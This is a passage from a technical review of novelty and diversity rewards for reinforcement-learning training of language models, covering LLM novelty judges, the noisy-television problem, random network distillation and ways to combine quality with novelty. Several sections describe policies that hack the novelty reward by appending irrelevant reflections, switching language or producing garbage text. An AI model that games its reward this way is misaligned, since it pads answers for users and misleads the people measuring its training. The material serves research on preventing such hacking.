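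A judge's stability on one kind of text didn't carry over to another. When people had written both ideas, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who had tested the judges only on human writing would have picked GPT-5.4 as the more stable one.

Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the judges five abstracts of related work. This raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. In one case, a judge without the abstracts agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but dismissed it as a combination of known parts after receiving papers that each covered one of the concepts. The opposite error also occurred, when the judge first recognised an idea as a mix of known components but then rated it novel compared with the particular papers it was given.

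### What carries over to training

Judging the novelty of a response in a training run is easier than reviewing a research idea. A research idea may resemble a paper that isn't in the judge's prompt, whereas the responses to compare a new response with are all there. The judge also only has to decide whether the response is different, not whether the difference is a worthwhile advance. In the evolutionary search experiments described earlier, a language model agreed with a person about what kind of text it was reading as often as two people agreed with each other, which gives some direct support for using models to sort responses by kind.

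RINoBench is the strongest evidence that a lack of information doesn't fully explain the poor results, because its judges were given related work and still rated novelty poorly. DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL and Poly-EPO don't need a model to rate novelty. Their models only decide which responses belong together, and a formula computes the score from those groups. A memory-based reward could also avoid ratings by having a model judge only whether the new response matches any stored one.

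Sensitivity to wording probably carries over to judging strategies, because "strategy" is about as vague as "novelty". For example, completing the square to solve a quadratic equation could count as a separate strategy or as part of the algebra that leads to the quadratic formula. The judge in Uniqueness-Aware RL chooses its own criteria for each problem, so it may draw finer distinctions between solutions on one problem than on another.

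Sensitivity to the wording of the judge's prompt would affect training differently from evaluation. A training run normally keeps one prompt throughout, so this sensitivity doesn't make the reward noisy, but another reasonable wording might reward different responses and produce a different policy. Sternlicht and colleagues saw something similar when they used judges to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

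### Order, length and cost

The order in which texts appear can also affect a judge's verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair three times in each order and recorded a tie if the six verdicts split evenly. Depending on the set-up, Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts were tied on up to 35% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on more than half. Order effects and randomness can both produce such ties.

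Running the judge on every order is practical for two texts but not for eight, which have 40,320 possible orders. Shuffling the solutions before each call would at least keep any one position from being favoured throughout training. The remaining errors would act as noise, which does less harm than a steady bias because it partly averages out over many updates.

Repeated calls add up quickly. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so judging each pair six times would take 168 calls per problem, or about 21,500 per training step with Poly-EPO's 128 problems. Poly-EPO makes one call per problem, or 128 per step and about 106,000 over its two passes through the data. DARLING's pairwise approach remains practical because its classifier is small and only labels pairs. With 32 prompts per step, it compares 896 pairs.

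Cheaper judges can do better than more expensive ones. Sternlicht and colleagues compared a single well-prompted model with two specialised systems for checking the novelty of ideas. Even with the cheapest prompt, the model did better than both systems, at up to 32 times lower cost. Having the judges reason less before answering usually made little difference.

Sorting a whole group in one call can make the prompt very long. Hu and colleagues allow solutions of up to 20,480 tokens for two of their models, so eight solutions could take up about 164,000 tokens. Orney and colleagues warn that many judges still reason poorly over such long inputs. DARLING avoids this problem for chat responses because it limits them to 1,024 tokens and its classifier takes only two at a time as input.

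Prompt length would be a bigger problem for a judge that compares each response with stored earlier ones. If MEDS stored its 80 wrong solutions to a problem as 4,000-token texts instead of short lists of numbers, a judge would have to read 320,000 tokens to rate one new solution. Storing one example of each strategy would shorten the prompt, but an early mistake in sorting solutions by strategy would affect every later comparison.

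### A policy that learns to please the judge

A judge's mistakes can matter much more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy produces more of whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. Orney and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking as a limitation of their method. A solution could announce an unusual method in its first line and then do the usual calculation, or it could add a second, pointless derivation. If the judge puts such solutions in groups of their own, the policy learns to make these superficial changes.

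An example from Li and colleagues shows how this might begin. A user asks for one online shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is needed. Before training, the model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a few sentences of justification each time. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. A shopper would probably count three suggestions, and might be annoyed by the reasons. If the classifier also treats the two answers as different, the policy can raise its novelty score by varying its explanations instead of its recommendations. One example isn't enough to show that this is why the explanations appeared.

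Using the same judge to supply the reward and measure the result is therefore a problem. Orney and colleagues report that the number of strategies among correct solutions rose steadily under Poly-EPO, stayed flat under GRPO with the bonus, and eventually fell under plain GRPO. But the model that counted those strategies had also rewarded them. The rise in pass@$k$ is more convincing because it is scored by an automatic check of the final answer, which a misleading description of the method can't influence. However, pass@$k$ measures whether problems get solved, so it can't confirm that the strategies differ.

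Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, usually three to five per problem, and merged those that used the same idea. They then sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, and matched the correct ones to the human methods by hand. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and equally many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five human methods, while the original found two.

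Judge-based rewards need this kind of evidence, but there is not much of it yet. The models differed on four problems, and if they were equally good, one of them would win all four by chance about one time in eight. Only correct solutions counted, so a model that solves a problem more often also has more chances to cover another method. The baseline was the original model, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding rare strategies and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

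## Why random text can look novel

Most of the novelty measures described so far would give the random string "qx7 vlorp 88 zzt" a high score. Reinforcement-learning researchers had the same problem with agents that explore games and mazes, long before anyone trained language models with novelty rewards.

### The noisy television

Many tasks give an agent no reward until it has done a long series of things right, so an agent that acts at random rarely gets a reward to learn from. *Prediction-error curiosity* adds a reward for exploring. A second network learns to predict what the agent will see after each action, and the agent earns a reward equal to the network's error. As places become familiar, the error and the reward shrink, which pushes the agent towards places it hasn't seen.

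In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored more points than random play, although it wasn't trained on the points.

Prediction error can stay high because the agent has not seen enough of a place or because what happens there is random. When it is random, even a perfect predictor keeps making errors, so a reward based on prediction error never fades. The standard example is a television that shows random images, which an agent with this reward has an incentive to keep watching.

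Burda's group tested this television in a nine-room maze, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent did not find it in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it usually learned to get there every time. The group then added the television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The distraction was therefore strong but could be overcome, at least by agents that also had a real reward to find.

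*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. It also explains why one defence fails when the agent can change the channel. The defence is to predict only the features of a scene that depend on the agent's actions. This filters out a television that runs by itself, but if the agent holds the remote control, the picture depends on its actions and the filter lets it through.

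### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to take the randomness out of the prediction task. Their method, RND, uses the same pair of networks as BR-NS, the archive replacement described earlier. A predictor $\hat f$ learns to copy a frozen random target network $f$ on whatever the agent sees, and the bonus is the remaining error:

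$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

The target always gives the same output for the same input, so a correct prediction exists. A large error therefore mostly means the predictor was trained on few similar examples. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of the digit zero and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

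They then compared RND with an older bonus for failing to predict the next observation. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, the agent with the older bonus averaged 400, and an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497. In these experiments the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, which unintentionally had the same effect as a noisy television. The agent with the older bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across.

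Once the RND agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states are hard to reach, and so remain rare in the agent's experience. Similarly, a lot of text is rare because writers have good reason to avoid it.

RND also does not remove randomness from the inputs. A screen of static that never repeats an image keeps giving the predictor inputs it has not seen, so the bonus fades only if what the predictor learned from old static carries over to new static. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists such generalisation as a serious drawback of RND because it makes the bonus disappear over time, but for noise this would be an advantage.

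### The argument for text

The argument that a novelty reward favours random text has four steps:

1. A novelty reward pays for distance from a reference set.
2. Random strings lie far from that set and far from one another.
3. Their supply has no practical end. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens.
4. So a policy can go on collecting the reward for as long as it writes random strings.

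The argument depends on its second step, since the first is a definition and the third is arithmetic. That step holds almost exactly for measures based on shared runs of words. For example, two random texts of 1,000 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, have about one chance in six trillion of sharing a four-word run.

Random text also scores high when the reward is a frozen model's surprise, just as static on a screen is surprising to a model that predicts images. If every token is drawn uniformly at random from 100,000, the average loss per token is at least $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$ under any model, because no model can do better on average than giving every token equal probability.

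The second step is much less certain for embeddings. A 768-dimensional space can hold more than $10^{40}$ directions with no two having a similarity above 0.5. But an embedding model learns from ordinary language, and it may place all gibberish in one small region, much as it groups texts on the same topic. Suppose random strings typically have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to everything else. The first one to enter a memory scores 0.9, and the next scores 0.05. If their similarity to each other is also 0.1, each scores about 0.9. No published measurement seems to show which case is closer to the truth for the embedding models in use.

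How much this matters depends on the reference set:

| Reference set | If gibberish falls in one region | If gibberish is scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a frozen model | Pays in full every time | Pays in full every time |
| Siblings | Pays while it is rare in the group | Pays every time |
| Growing memory | Pays until the memory holds a few examples | Pays every time |

When responses are compared with a frozen set, similarity between random strings doesn't affect their scores, because the set never grows. When they are compared with siblings (other responses to the same prompt), one random string among seven sensible answers is far from all of them, but several random strings lower each other's scores. Only a growing memory could eventually stop all gibberish from scoring as novel. Even then, shuffled words, mixed alphabets and lists of digits might be far from each other, so the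 policy could switch to another kind as each stopped scoring well.

In one respect, noise is a worse problem for a language model than for the agent in the maze. The agent had to find the television first, but the model can write noise itself in reply to any prompt. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is its own source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

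GRPO offers some protection against random text because it reinforces only what the policy samples, and a pretrained model almost never writes a random string. It quite often adds an aside or switches to another language, however, so the policy will probably find these smaller departures first and move towards noise only if each further step keeps raising the reward.

### What trained policies wrote

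The best-documented case fits this expectation. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's equivalence classifier with a count of four-word sequences. They measured a response's novelty as the share of its sequences that appeared in none of the other responses to the same prompt. The reward was this share if the final answer was correct and zero otherwise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty.

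The policy often raised its score by writing in a different language or by commenting on how hard the problem was. In one example, the response gives its final answer, 8, then continues under new headings, describing which part felt "fuzzy", what the model has learned, and how it would rate the problem's difficulty.

Adding such an afterword raises the score under this formula. Suppose a correct solution has 200 four-word sequences and its siblings share half of them, so that it scores 0.5. If the model adds 200 more sequences that no sibling contains, the score rises to 300/400, or 0.75, even though the mathematics is the same. Random characters would raise the score just as much, but a model can produce reflections far more easily.

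The table gives average scores on four competition tests, in percent.

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Correctness × classifier (DARLING) | 26.9 | 61.0 |

A loss of 0.9 points in accuracy is small, and pass@128 rose slightly, but three of the four tests have only 30 questions each. The harm is clearer on the fourth, OlympiadBench, which has 675 questions. Accuracy there fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, and pass@128 fell from 70.4% to 67.5%. Neither measure reflects the most obvious problem, which is that the reader gets several paragraphs of irrelevant text.

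The same four-word measure did no such damage on chat prompts. Training with it gave a win rate of 53.8% on AlpacaEval, a test scored by GPT-4o, compared with 48.7% for quality-only training, or 52.6% for quality-only training without dividing by the standard deviation. In the chat runs, a reward model scored the whole response, so rambling after the answer could lower the quality reward. Those runs also had a small KL penalty and a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 8,192, so it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

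Embeddings don't prevent the exploit. Chen and colleagues encountered it while developing their determinant reward, DQO. When the quality reward depended only on the final answer, the policy gave the correct answer first and then added random content to raise its diversity. They tried also accounting for similarity to the prompt, but the policy exploited that too. A reward model that scored the whole response avoided the problem, so they used one even for school mathematics, where a program could have checked the answers.

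Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found a more extreme version of this problem with RND in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. Their target and predictor networks take as input the language model's internal activations, averaged over the response. When they gave the bonus to every response, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". The predictor kept learning from the model's outputs throughout, so in principle the garbage could have become familiar and lost its bonus, but evidently this did not happen fast enough to keep training stable.

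### Fluent text with nothing new in it

Fluent text can also score as novel without containing a new idea. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) built a sampler that favours unexpected words and needs no training. When the model's uncertainty about the next word is moderate, the sampler favours words whose embeddings are far from the recent context. It never picks a word with less than 5% of the probability of the most likely one, so every choice remains plausible.

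With this sampler, the share of four-word sequences absent from the model's training corpus roughly doubled, and long copied passages became a quarter as common. But Ono Filho found no detectable difference between its ideas and those from ordinary sampling. This fits the human judgments of unfamiliar word sequences described in the first section. A gibberish filter would pass nearly all such text.

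Old text can also score as new. In another experiment, Ono Filho interrupted a model's story every few hundred tokens with one of four stock sentences, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". When a stock sentence was repeated, the model often copied what it had written after that sentence the last time. With interruptions every 150 to 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages that followed them were mostly word-for-word repeats. An LLM judge that saw only the previous 600 tokens scored these repeats as surprising. A judge with a short reference set can therefore reward repetition as well as noise.

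### The KL penalty and gibberish detectors

The formula from the first section shows how strong a KL penalty has to be to rule out random text. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish once in a billion responses, and gibberish earns 0.5 more in total reward than a normal answer. The best policy then multiplies the odds of gibberish by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 150, and gibberish remains extremely rare. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the best policy writes almost nothing but gibberish. Gibberish and normal answers are equally likely at about $\beta = 0.024$.

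Li and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ for chat and zero for mathematics. At such settings, the penalty is too weak to rule out gibberish if it earns this much reward. The main safeguard is that the policy hardly ever samples gibberish.

The penalty is even less effective against an afterword. If the reference model adds an afterword to 1% of its responses, and the afterword earns the same 0.5, the break-even point is about $\beta = 0.11$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy would write gibberish about twice in 100,000 responses but add the afterword more than 99% of the time. A stronger penalty would suppress both, but it would also suppress any excellent answer that the reference model rarely gives.

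The anchor to a reference model works better when nothing accumulates. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, use an error signal inspired by RND while sampling and leave the language model's weights alone. A small network watches a batch of responses as the model writes them, and learns to predict the model's last-layer activations from its first-layer ones. Its predictions imply a probability $q(z)$ for each next token $z$, and the method samples from

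$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{q(z)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. A token gains probability when the model favours it more than the small network expected, as happens on lines of thought that the batch has not yet explored. A nonsense token that is improbable by both estimates gets no special boost. Zeng and colleagues report that reasoning models reach a given pass@k with fewer samples. Any bad push also ends with the batch, whereas in training it would change the policy for good.

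Researchers who train models to attack chatbots use a gibberish detector to penalise nonsense directly. The detector catches random characters, but it may miss the afterword about the mathematics problem, which is all grammatical English. It may also penalise text that is unusual for good reasons, such as formulas, code or an invented name for a café.

### Paying only for correct answers

Most methods for mathematics give the novelty reward only to correct answers. Hu and colleagues call this restriction essential, and Maniparambil and colleagues also apply it to their surprise bonus to avoid rewarding text that is merely improbable. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds an upper limit on the diversity reward to reduce how much the policy can earn by exploiting it.

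*CDE* (2025) limits its bonus for improbable responses to a fixed fraction of the absolute value of the quality reward. A wrong answer that scores 0 therefore gets no bonus, but one that scores −1 can still get a limited bonus.

A gate removes the reward for noise that contains no answer. In mathematics, though, the checker checks only the final answer and ignores the rest of the response. DARLING's four-word version had a gate, since it multiplied novelty by correctness, but the policy wrote its reflections after the correct answer. A reward model that scores the whole response closes this gap, as it did for DQO, but the defence then depends on how accurately the model scores strange text.

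### Coarser measures of sameness

If a measure counts only differences in strategy, adding an afterword doesn't raise the score, because the strategy stays the same. DARLING's classifier comes close to measuring only strategy, which may be why it did so much better than the four-word count in the same experiment. But it disagreed with its training labels on 11% of 200 held-out pairs of solutions, and training tends to reinforce responses that the classifier wrongly scores as different.

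A coarse measure also needs to group all meaningless responses together, so that the novelty reward for gibberish falls quickly as more of it appears. If it treats two random strings as different answers, each one earns the full reward, however coarse the measure is otherwise. The designer can test this beforehand by giving the classifier pairs of random strings and checking whether it groups them together.

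A novelty measure can also be too coarse. One that distinguished only wordplay from place names would not reward a policy for producing a second, better place name.

### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's first answer to the noisy television was to reward a fall in prediction error, now often called *learning progress*. For an observation $x$, it is

$$\text{error on } x \text{ before training} - \text{error on } x \text{ after training}$$

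Only something new that the predictor can learn gives much reward. A familiar scene gives almost none because the prediction error is already low, and static should give almost none because the error stays high.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two ideas in a simulated grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each have a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, which the agent sees on every visit. The other half show a new random picture on each visit. The table shows the average prediction error on the fixed, learnable half after 35,000 steps.

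| Exploration reward | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress, in Schmidhuber's early form | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |

A predictor that guessed mid-grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the network had learned essentially nothing about the learnable part of the grid from plain curiosity. Rewarding learning progress largely kept the agent away from the screen, but moving at random did slightly better, so avoiding the screen is not enough to make an agent explore well.

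Burda and colleagues point out that measuring how much each new observation improves a predictor takes a lot of computation. A large network can also memorise a random string, and the resulting drop in its error on that string looks like progress. To avoid this, a designer would have to measure the improvement on other texts of the same kind.

Rewarding a predictor's learning progress removes the reward for pure noise but not for pointless patterns. If a policy spells every word backwards, the predictor can learn the rule, and the reward fades as it learns. The policy could then switch to another rule, such as reversing every second word or swapping certain letters, and there are endlessly many such rules.

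Few people seem to have applied Schmidhuber's later theory of curiosity, as a search for better compression, to language models. The nearest attempt may be *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which offers an optional "usefulness bonus" inspired by the theory. It also has a separate diversity bonus for responses whose internal activations point in directions that the other responses barely cover. The diversity bonus has the usual weakness of novelty rewards, since the activations for nonsense may well point in such directions.

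### Exploring with a separate model

Punjwani and Goldblum found that a correctness gate did not remove all the harm from an RND bonus. Adding the gated bonus to ordinary training increased diversity, but mathematical performance fell slightly and scores on general-knowledge tests fell below those of the original model. They argue that a reward for correct mathematics covers only a narrow part of what a model knows, so it can't detect or repair damage elsewhere.

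They therefore give the bonus to a separate copy of the model, the *explorer*, which nobody will deploy. For each problem, they keep only the explorer's shortest solution that is correct, within a length limit and free of repetition loops. A second copy, the *student*, learns to imitate at most 500 of these solutions and then trains on correctness alone.

Keeping the shortest solution should remove most afterwords, since the same solution without one is shorter. On three small models, the student outperformed DAPO trained for four times as many steps without a novelty bonus. The student doesn't inherit the explorer's weights, so it picks up the explorer's bad habits only if they survive the filter. The filter depends on an automatic check of the answer, so it is unclear how to apply the method to stories or advice.

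## Combining novelty with quality

GRPO needs one number for each response, so separate quality and novelty scores have to be combined. The rule for combining them can determine whether the policy learns to give sensible answers such as "The Harbour Cup" or to write gibberish.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

Let $q$ be a response's quality and $n$ its novelty. The reward can be a sum, $q + wn$, where the weight $w$ sets how much novelty counts, or a product, $q \times n$. With a *gate*, the reward includes the novelty term $wn$ only if quality reaches a threshold, and is otherwise just $q$. The table applies these rules to the four café names, using the distance to the nearest sibling as $n$.

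| Response | Quality | Novelty | Sum, $w = 1$ | Sum, $w = 2$ | Product | Gate at 0.5, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Tide and Thyme | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| A′, Thyme and Tide | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| B, The Harbour Cup | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.7 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| G, random string | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

With a weight of 2, the random string scores highest. B overtakes A at a weight of 0.44, and G ties with A at 1 and passes B at about 1.6. Only weights between 0.44 and 1 rank the names as most people would want, which is B, then A, then G. The designer doesn't know this range in advance, and it depends on the units. If the reward model gave scores ten times as large, the weights would need to be ten times as large too.

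Multiplying quality by novelty requires no weight, and rescaling either score leaves the ranking unchanged. But a product penalises low novelty as severely as low quality. A and G both score 0.045, so GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.58 and discourages a good name as strongly as a random string. This happens partly because nearest-neighbour distance gives near-copies almost no novelty. DARLING instead multiplies quality by the share of siblings that differ, which is 2/3 for A and A′ and 1 for B and G. The products for A, A′, B and G are then 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.05, which is a sensible ranking.

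Multiplying quality by novelty also creates the wrong incentive when quality can be negative. If a wrong answer has a quality of −1, its reward is −1 when its novelty is 1 but −0.2 when its novelty is 0.2, so the policy learns to repeat its usual mistakes.

The gate keeps out the random string but guarantees only the minimum quality. Above the threshold, novelty still counts twice as much as quality in this example. A dull name with a quality of 0.5 and a distance of 0.9 would score 2.3 and beat B. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would keep out the dull name but also remove B's bonus.

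When quality is either 0 or 1, as in mathematics, multiplying it by novelty also works as a gate. However, a correct solution that copies a sibling scores almost nothing under a product but at least 1 under a gated sum.

### The product and the sum in practice

Li and colleagues multiplied the two rewards in DARLING because they expected the one with the larger scale to dominate if they added them. They tested both rules on chat prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first three columns are win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4o.

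| Reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Sum | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Product | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

Multiplying novelty by quality did slightly better on AlpacaEval and the distinct count, while adding them did slightly better on both parts of ArenaHard, where the margins of error are about three points either way. Including a novelty reward mattered far more than how it was combined with quality.

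The comparison may also put the sum at a slight disadvantage. To put the two rewards on the same scale, Li and colleagues subtracted the mean from each and divided by the standard deviation. If they did this within each group, small differences in quality would have become large ones, a problem they identify elsewhere in the paper.

### How small the weight must be

A sum can put quality first if its novelty weight is small enough. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) derive a limit for problems whose answers earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. They consider a policy that maximises

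$$\mathbb{E}[q(y)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[d(y, y')]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent draws from the policy and $d$ is the distance between them. Suppose the policy moves a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from a wrong answer to a correct one. Average quality rises by $\varepsilon$. The novelty term can fall by at most about $2\lambda D\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the largest possible distance, and the 2 appears because a response can be either member of the pair. So if

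$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2D}$$

the move always pays, and the best policy never gives a wrong answer. All correct answers tie on quality, so novelty can decide how the policy divides its probability among them. Zhou and colleagues prove that it then uses every kind of correct solution, provided that solutions of different kinds are further apart than solutions of the same kind.

The café names differ in quality, so the weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to make up for B's lower score. Suppose the policy can choose only among A, B and the random string G. When $\lambda$ is below 0.2, the best policy always answers A. Between 0.2 and about 0.58 it mixes A and B, and above that it starts to include G. At $\lambda = 0.4$ it answers A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. A suitable weight exists in this example, but finding it required knowing every score and distance.

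### Constrained optimisation

A designer may find it easier to say how much quality is enough than how much novelty is worth. *Constrained optimisation* takes such a requirement directly:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[n] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[q] \ge c$$

The usual way to solve this is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[n] + \mu(\mathbb{E}[q] - c)$ and adjust the multiplier $\mu$ during training, raising it when average quality falls below $c$ and lowering it when average quality is above $c$. Quality takes priority because novelty can increase only as far as the quality requirement allows. Dividing by $\mu$ gives an ordinary sum with a novelty weight of $1/\mu$, so the method in effect searches for the weight automatically.

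The weakness is that the requirement applies only to average quality. Suppose the designer asks for an average of 0.6 and the café names keep the novelty scores in the table. The best policy then answers B about 85% of the time and writes gibberish (G) about 15% of the time, because B's quality of 0.7 is high enough to offset the gibberish in the average. The search settles on a weight of about 1.6, at which B and G tie. Ruling out G would take a quality requirement on each response, which a gate provides.

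### Reward bands in EVOL-RL

Zhou and colleagues' training method, EVOL-RL, puts quality before novelty by giving good and bad responses separate ranges of reward. It is meant for problems without known answers and builds on TTRL, which samples many solutions, takes the most common final answer as correct, and rewards the solutions that reach it. TTRL can raise accuracy, but it also makes the policy's answers more and more consistent, including when they are wrong.

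EVOL-RL samples 64 solutions to find the majority answer and uses 32 of them for the update. It gives each solution a raw novelty score by comparing embeddings of the reasoning:

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_i + m_i)$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the solution's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest solution on either side. The method then rescales the scores on each side so that the least novel solution gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With $\tilde{u}_i$ as the rescaled score, the reward is

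$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \beta \tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + \beta \tilde{u}_i & \text{if it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if there is no valid answer} \end{cases}$$

In this formula $\beta$ is the novelty weight, not the strength of a KL penalty. At the default of 0.5, majority solutions earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority solutions between −1 and −0.5. An unusual minority solution is penalized less than a common one, which helps preserve alternatives in case the majority is wrong, but it cannot outscore a majority solution. The two ranges meet at $\beta = 1.5$ and overlap above it.

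Zhou and colleagues tried five values on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 500 mathematics problems. The averages in the table cover three mathematics tests and a science test.

| $\beta$ | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 | Share of agreement above which a majority solution can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.3 | 59.4 | |
| 0 | 35.1 | 58.0 | |
| 0.5 | 38.4 | 67.0 | 83% |
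| 1.0 | 36.7 | 61.8 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 26.5 | 56.1 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 19.5 | 52.0 | 33% |

Results collapse once the bands meet, as expected from the design. At 1.5, the trained model does worse than the untrained one on both measures. But results already fall at 1.0, where every majority solution still outscores every minority one.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. A majority solution can fall below the group's mean, and so lose probability, when most of the group agrees with it. Suppose a share $p$ of the group is in the majority and the rescaled novelty averages one half on each side. The mean reward is then $1.5p - 1 + \beta/2$. This exceeds 0.5, the reward of the least novel majority solution, when

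$$p > 1 - \frac{\beta}{3}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, training discourages the most ordinary majority solution only if at least five-sixths of the group agrees. At $\beta = 1$, two-thirds is enough. Separate bands therefore preserve the order of the rewards, but they don't ensure that training makes a good solution more likely.

The rescaling has a similar side effect. If all the majority solutions are nearly identical, the one that differs by a few words still gets a score of 1. Zhou and colleagues tested how far rewording alone moves a solution by having another model rewrite 300 solutions without changing any step. The similarity between a rewrite and its original averaged 0.83, compared with 0.68 between separate solutions to the same problem. They take this as evidence that the embedding follows the reasoning. But these averages correspond to distances of 0.17 and 0.32, so rewording alone moves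 a solution about half as far as writing a separate one.

The novelty term still seems to work as intended. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one minority solution was right when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this rate fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. Over the full run, it fell from 47% to 34% under TTRL and stayed near 50% under EVOL-RL. Solutions also grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens between steps 40 and 105 under EVOL-RL, while they shortened slightly under TTRL. The rise in accuracy suggests that some of the extra text was useful reasoning.

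EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on updates that raise a response's probability. The effect of the novelty term depends on the training problems. Removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME24 from 43.2% to 27.0% when the model was trained on the 500 problems, but only from 40.9% to 35.6% when it was trained on AIME24 itself. In the second case, removing the entropy bonus lowered the score more.

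### Adding the bonus after normalisation

A designer can add the novelty bonus either before or after GRPO normalises the rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation. In ExTra, Hu and colleagues add it afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \gamma b_i$$

The bonus $b_i$ is 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct one, it is the distance to the nearest correct sibling or stored solution. ExTra stores only the six most recent correct solutions to each problem, which is the most one group can contain. An older solution can therefore earn the bonus again if the policy generates it again.

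The order matters most when every response in the group is correct. All the rewards are then 1, so only the bonuses differ. If the method adds the bonuses first, the advantage is

$$\frac{(1 + \gamma b_i) - \text{mean}(1 + \gamma b)}{\text{std}(1 + \gamma b)} = \frac{b_i - \text{mean}(b)}{\text{std}(b)}$$

The weight $\gamma$ cancels out, so novelty determines the whole update at full strength, however small $\gamma$ is. The size of the differences in novelty cancels too. Suppose three correct solutions have a novelty of 0.10 and a fourth has 0.12, perhaps because it words one line differently. The table shows the advantages with $\gamma = 1$.

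| When the bonus enters | Each of the three | The fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO normalises | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Before GRPO subtracts the mean, with no division | −0.005 | +0.015 |
| After GRPO normalises (ExTra) | +0.10 | +0.12 |

The numbers in the first row would be the same if the fourth solution had a novelty of 1 and the others 0. Training would discourage three correct solutions because of a trivial difference in wording.

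Adding the bonus before normalisation also distorts the advantages in groups with a wrong answer. For example, a group of six might have five correct solutions, one with a novelty of 0.8 and four with 0.05. Plain GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +0.45. Adding the bonus before normalisation lowers the four ordinary solutions to +0.10, because the unusual one raises both the mean and the spread. If the bonus is added afterwards, they get +0.50 and the unusual one gets +1.25.

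Hu and colleagues point out that, with their order, novelty never causes a correct answer to rank below a wrong one, and a group of wrong answers gets no reward for being varied. A small drawback is that when every answer is correct, all the advantages are zero or positive, so the update raises the probability of nearly everything the policy sampled. An equal increase for every response cancels out on average, but it adds noise from one step to the next.

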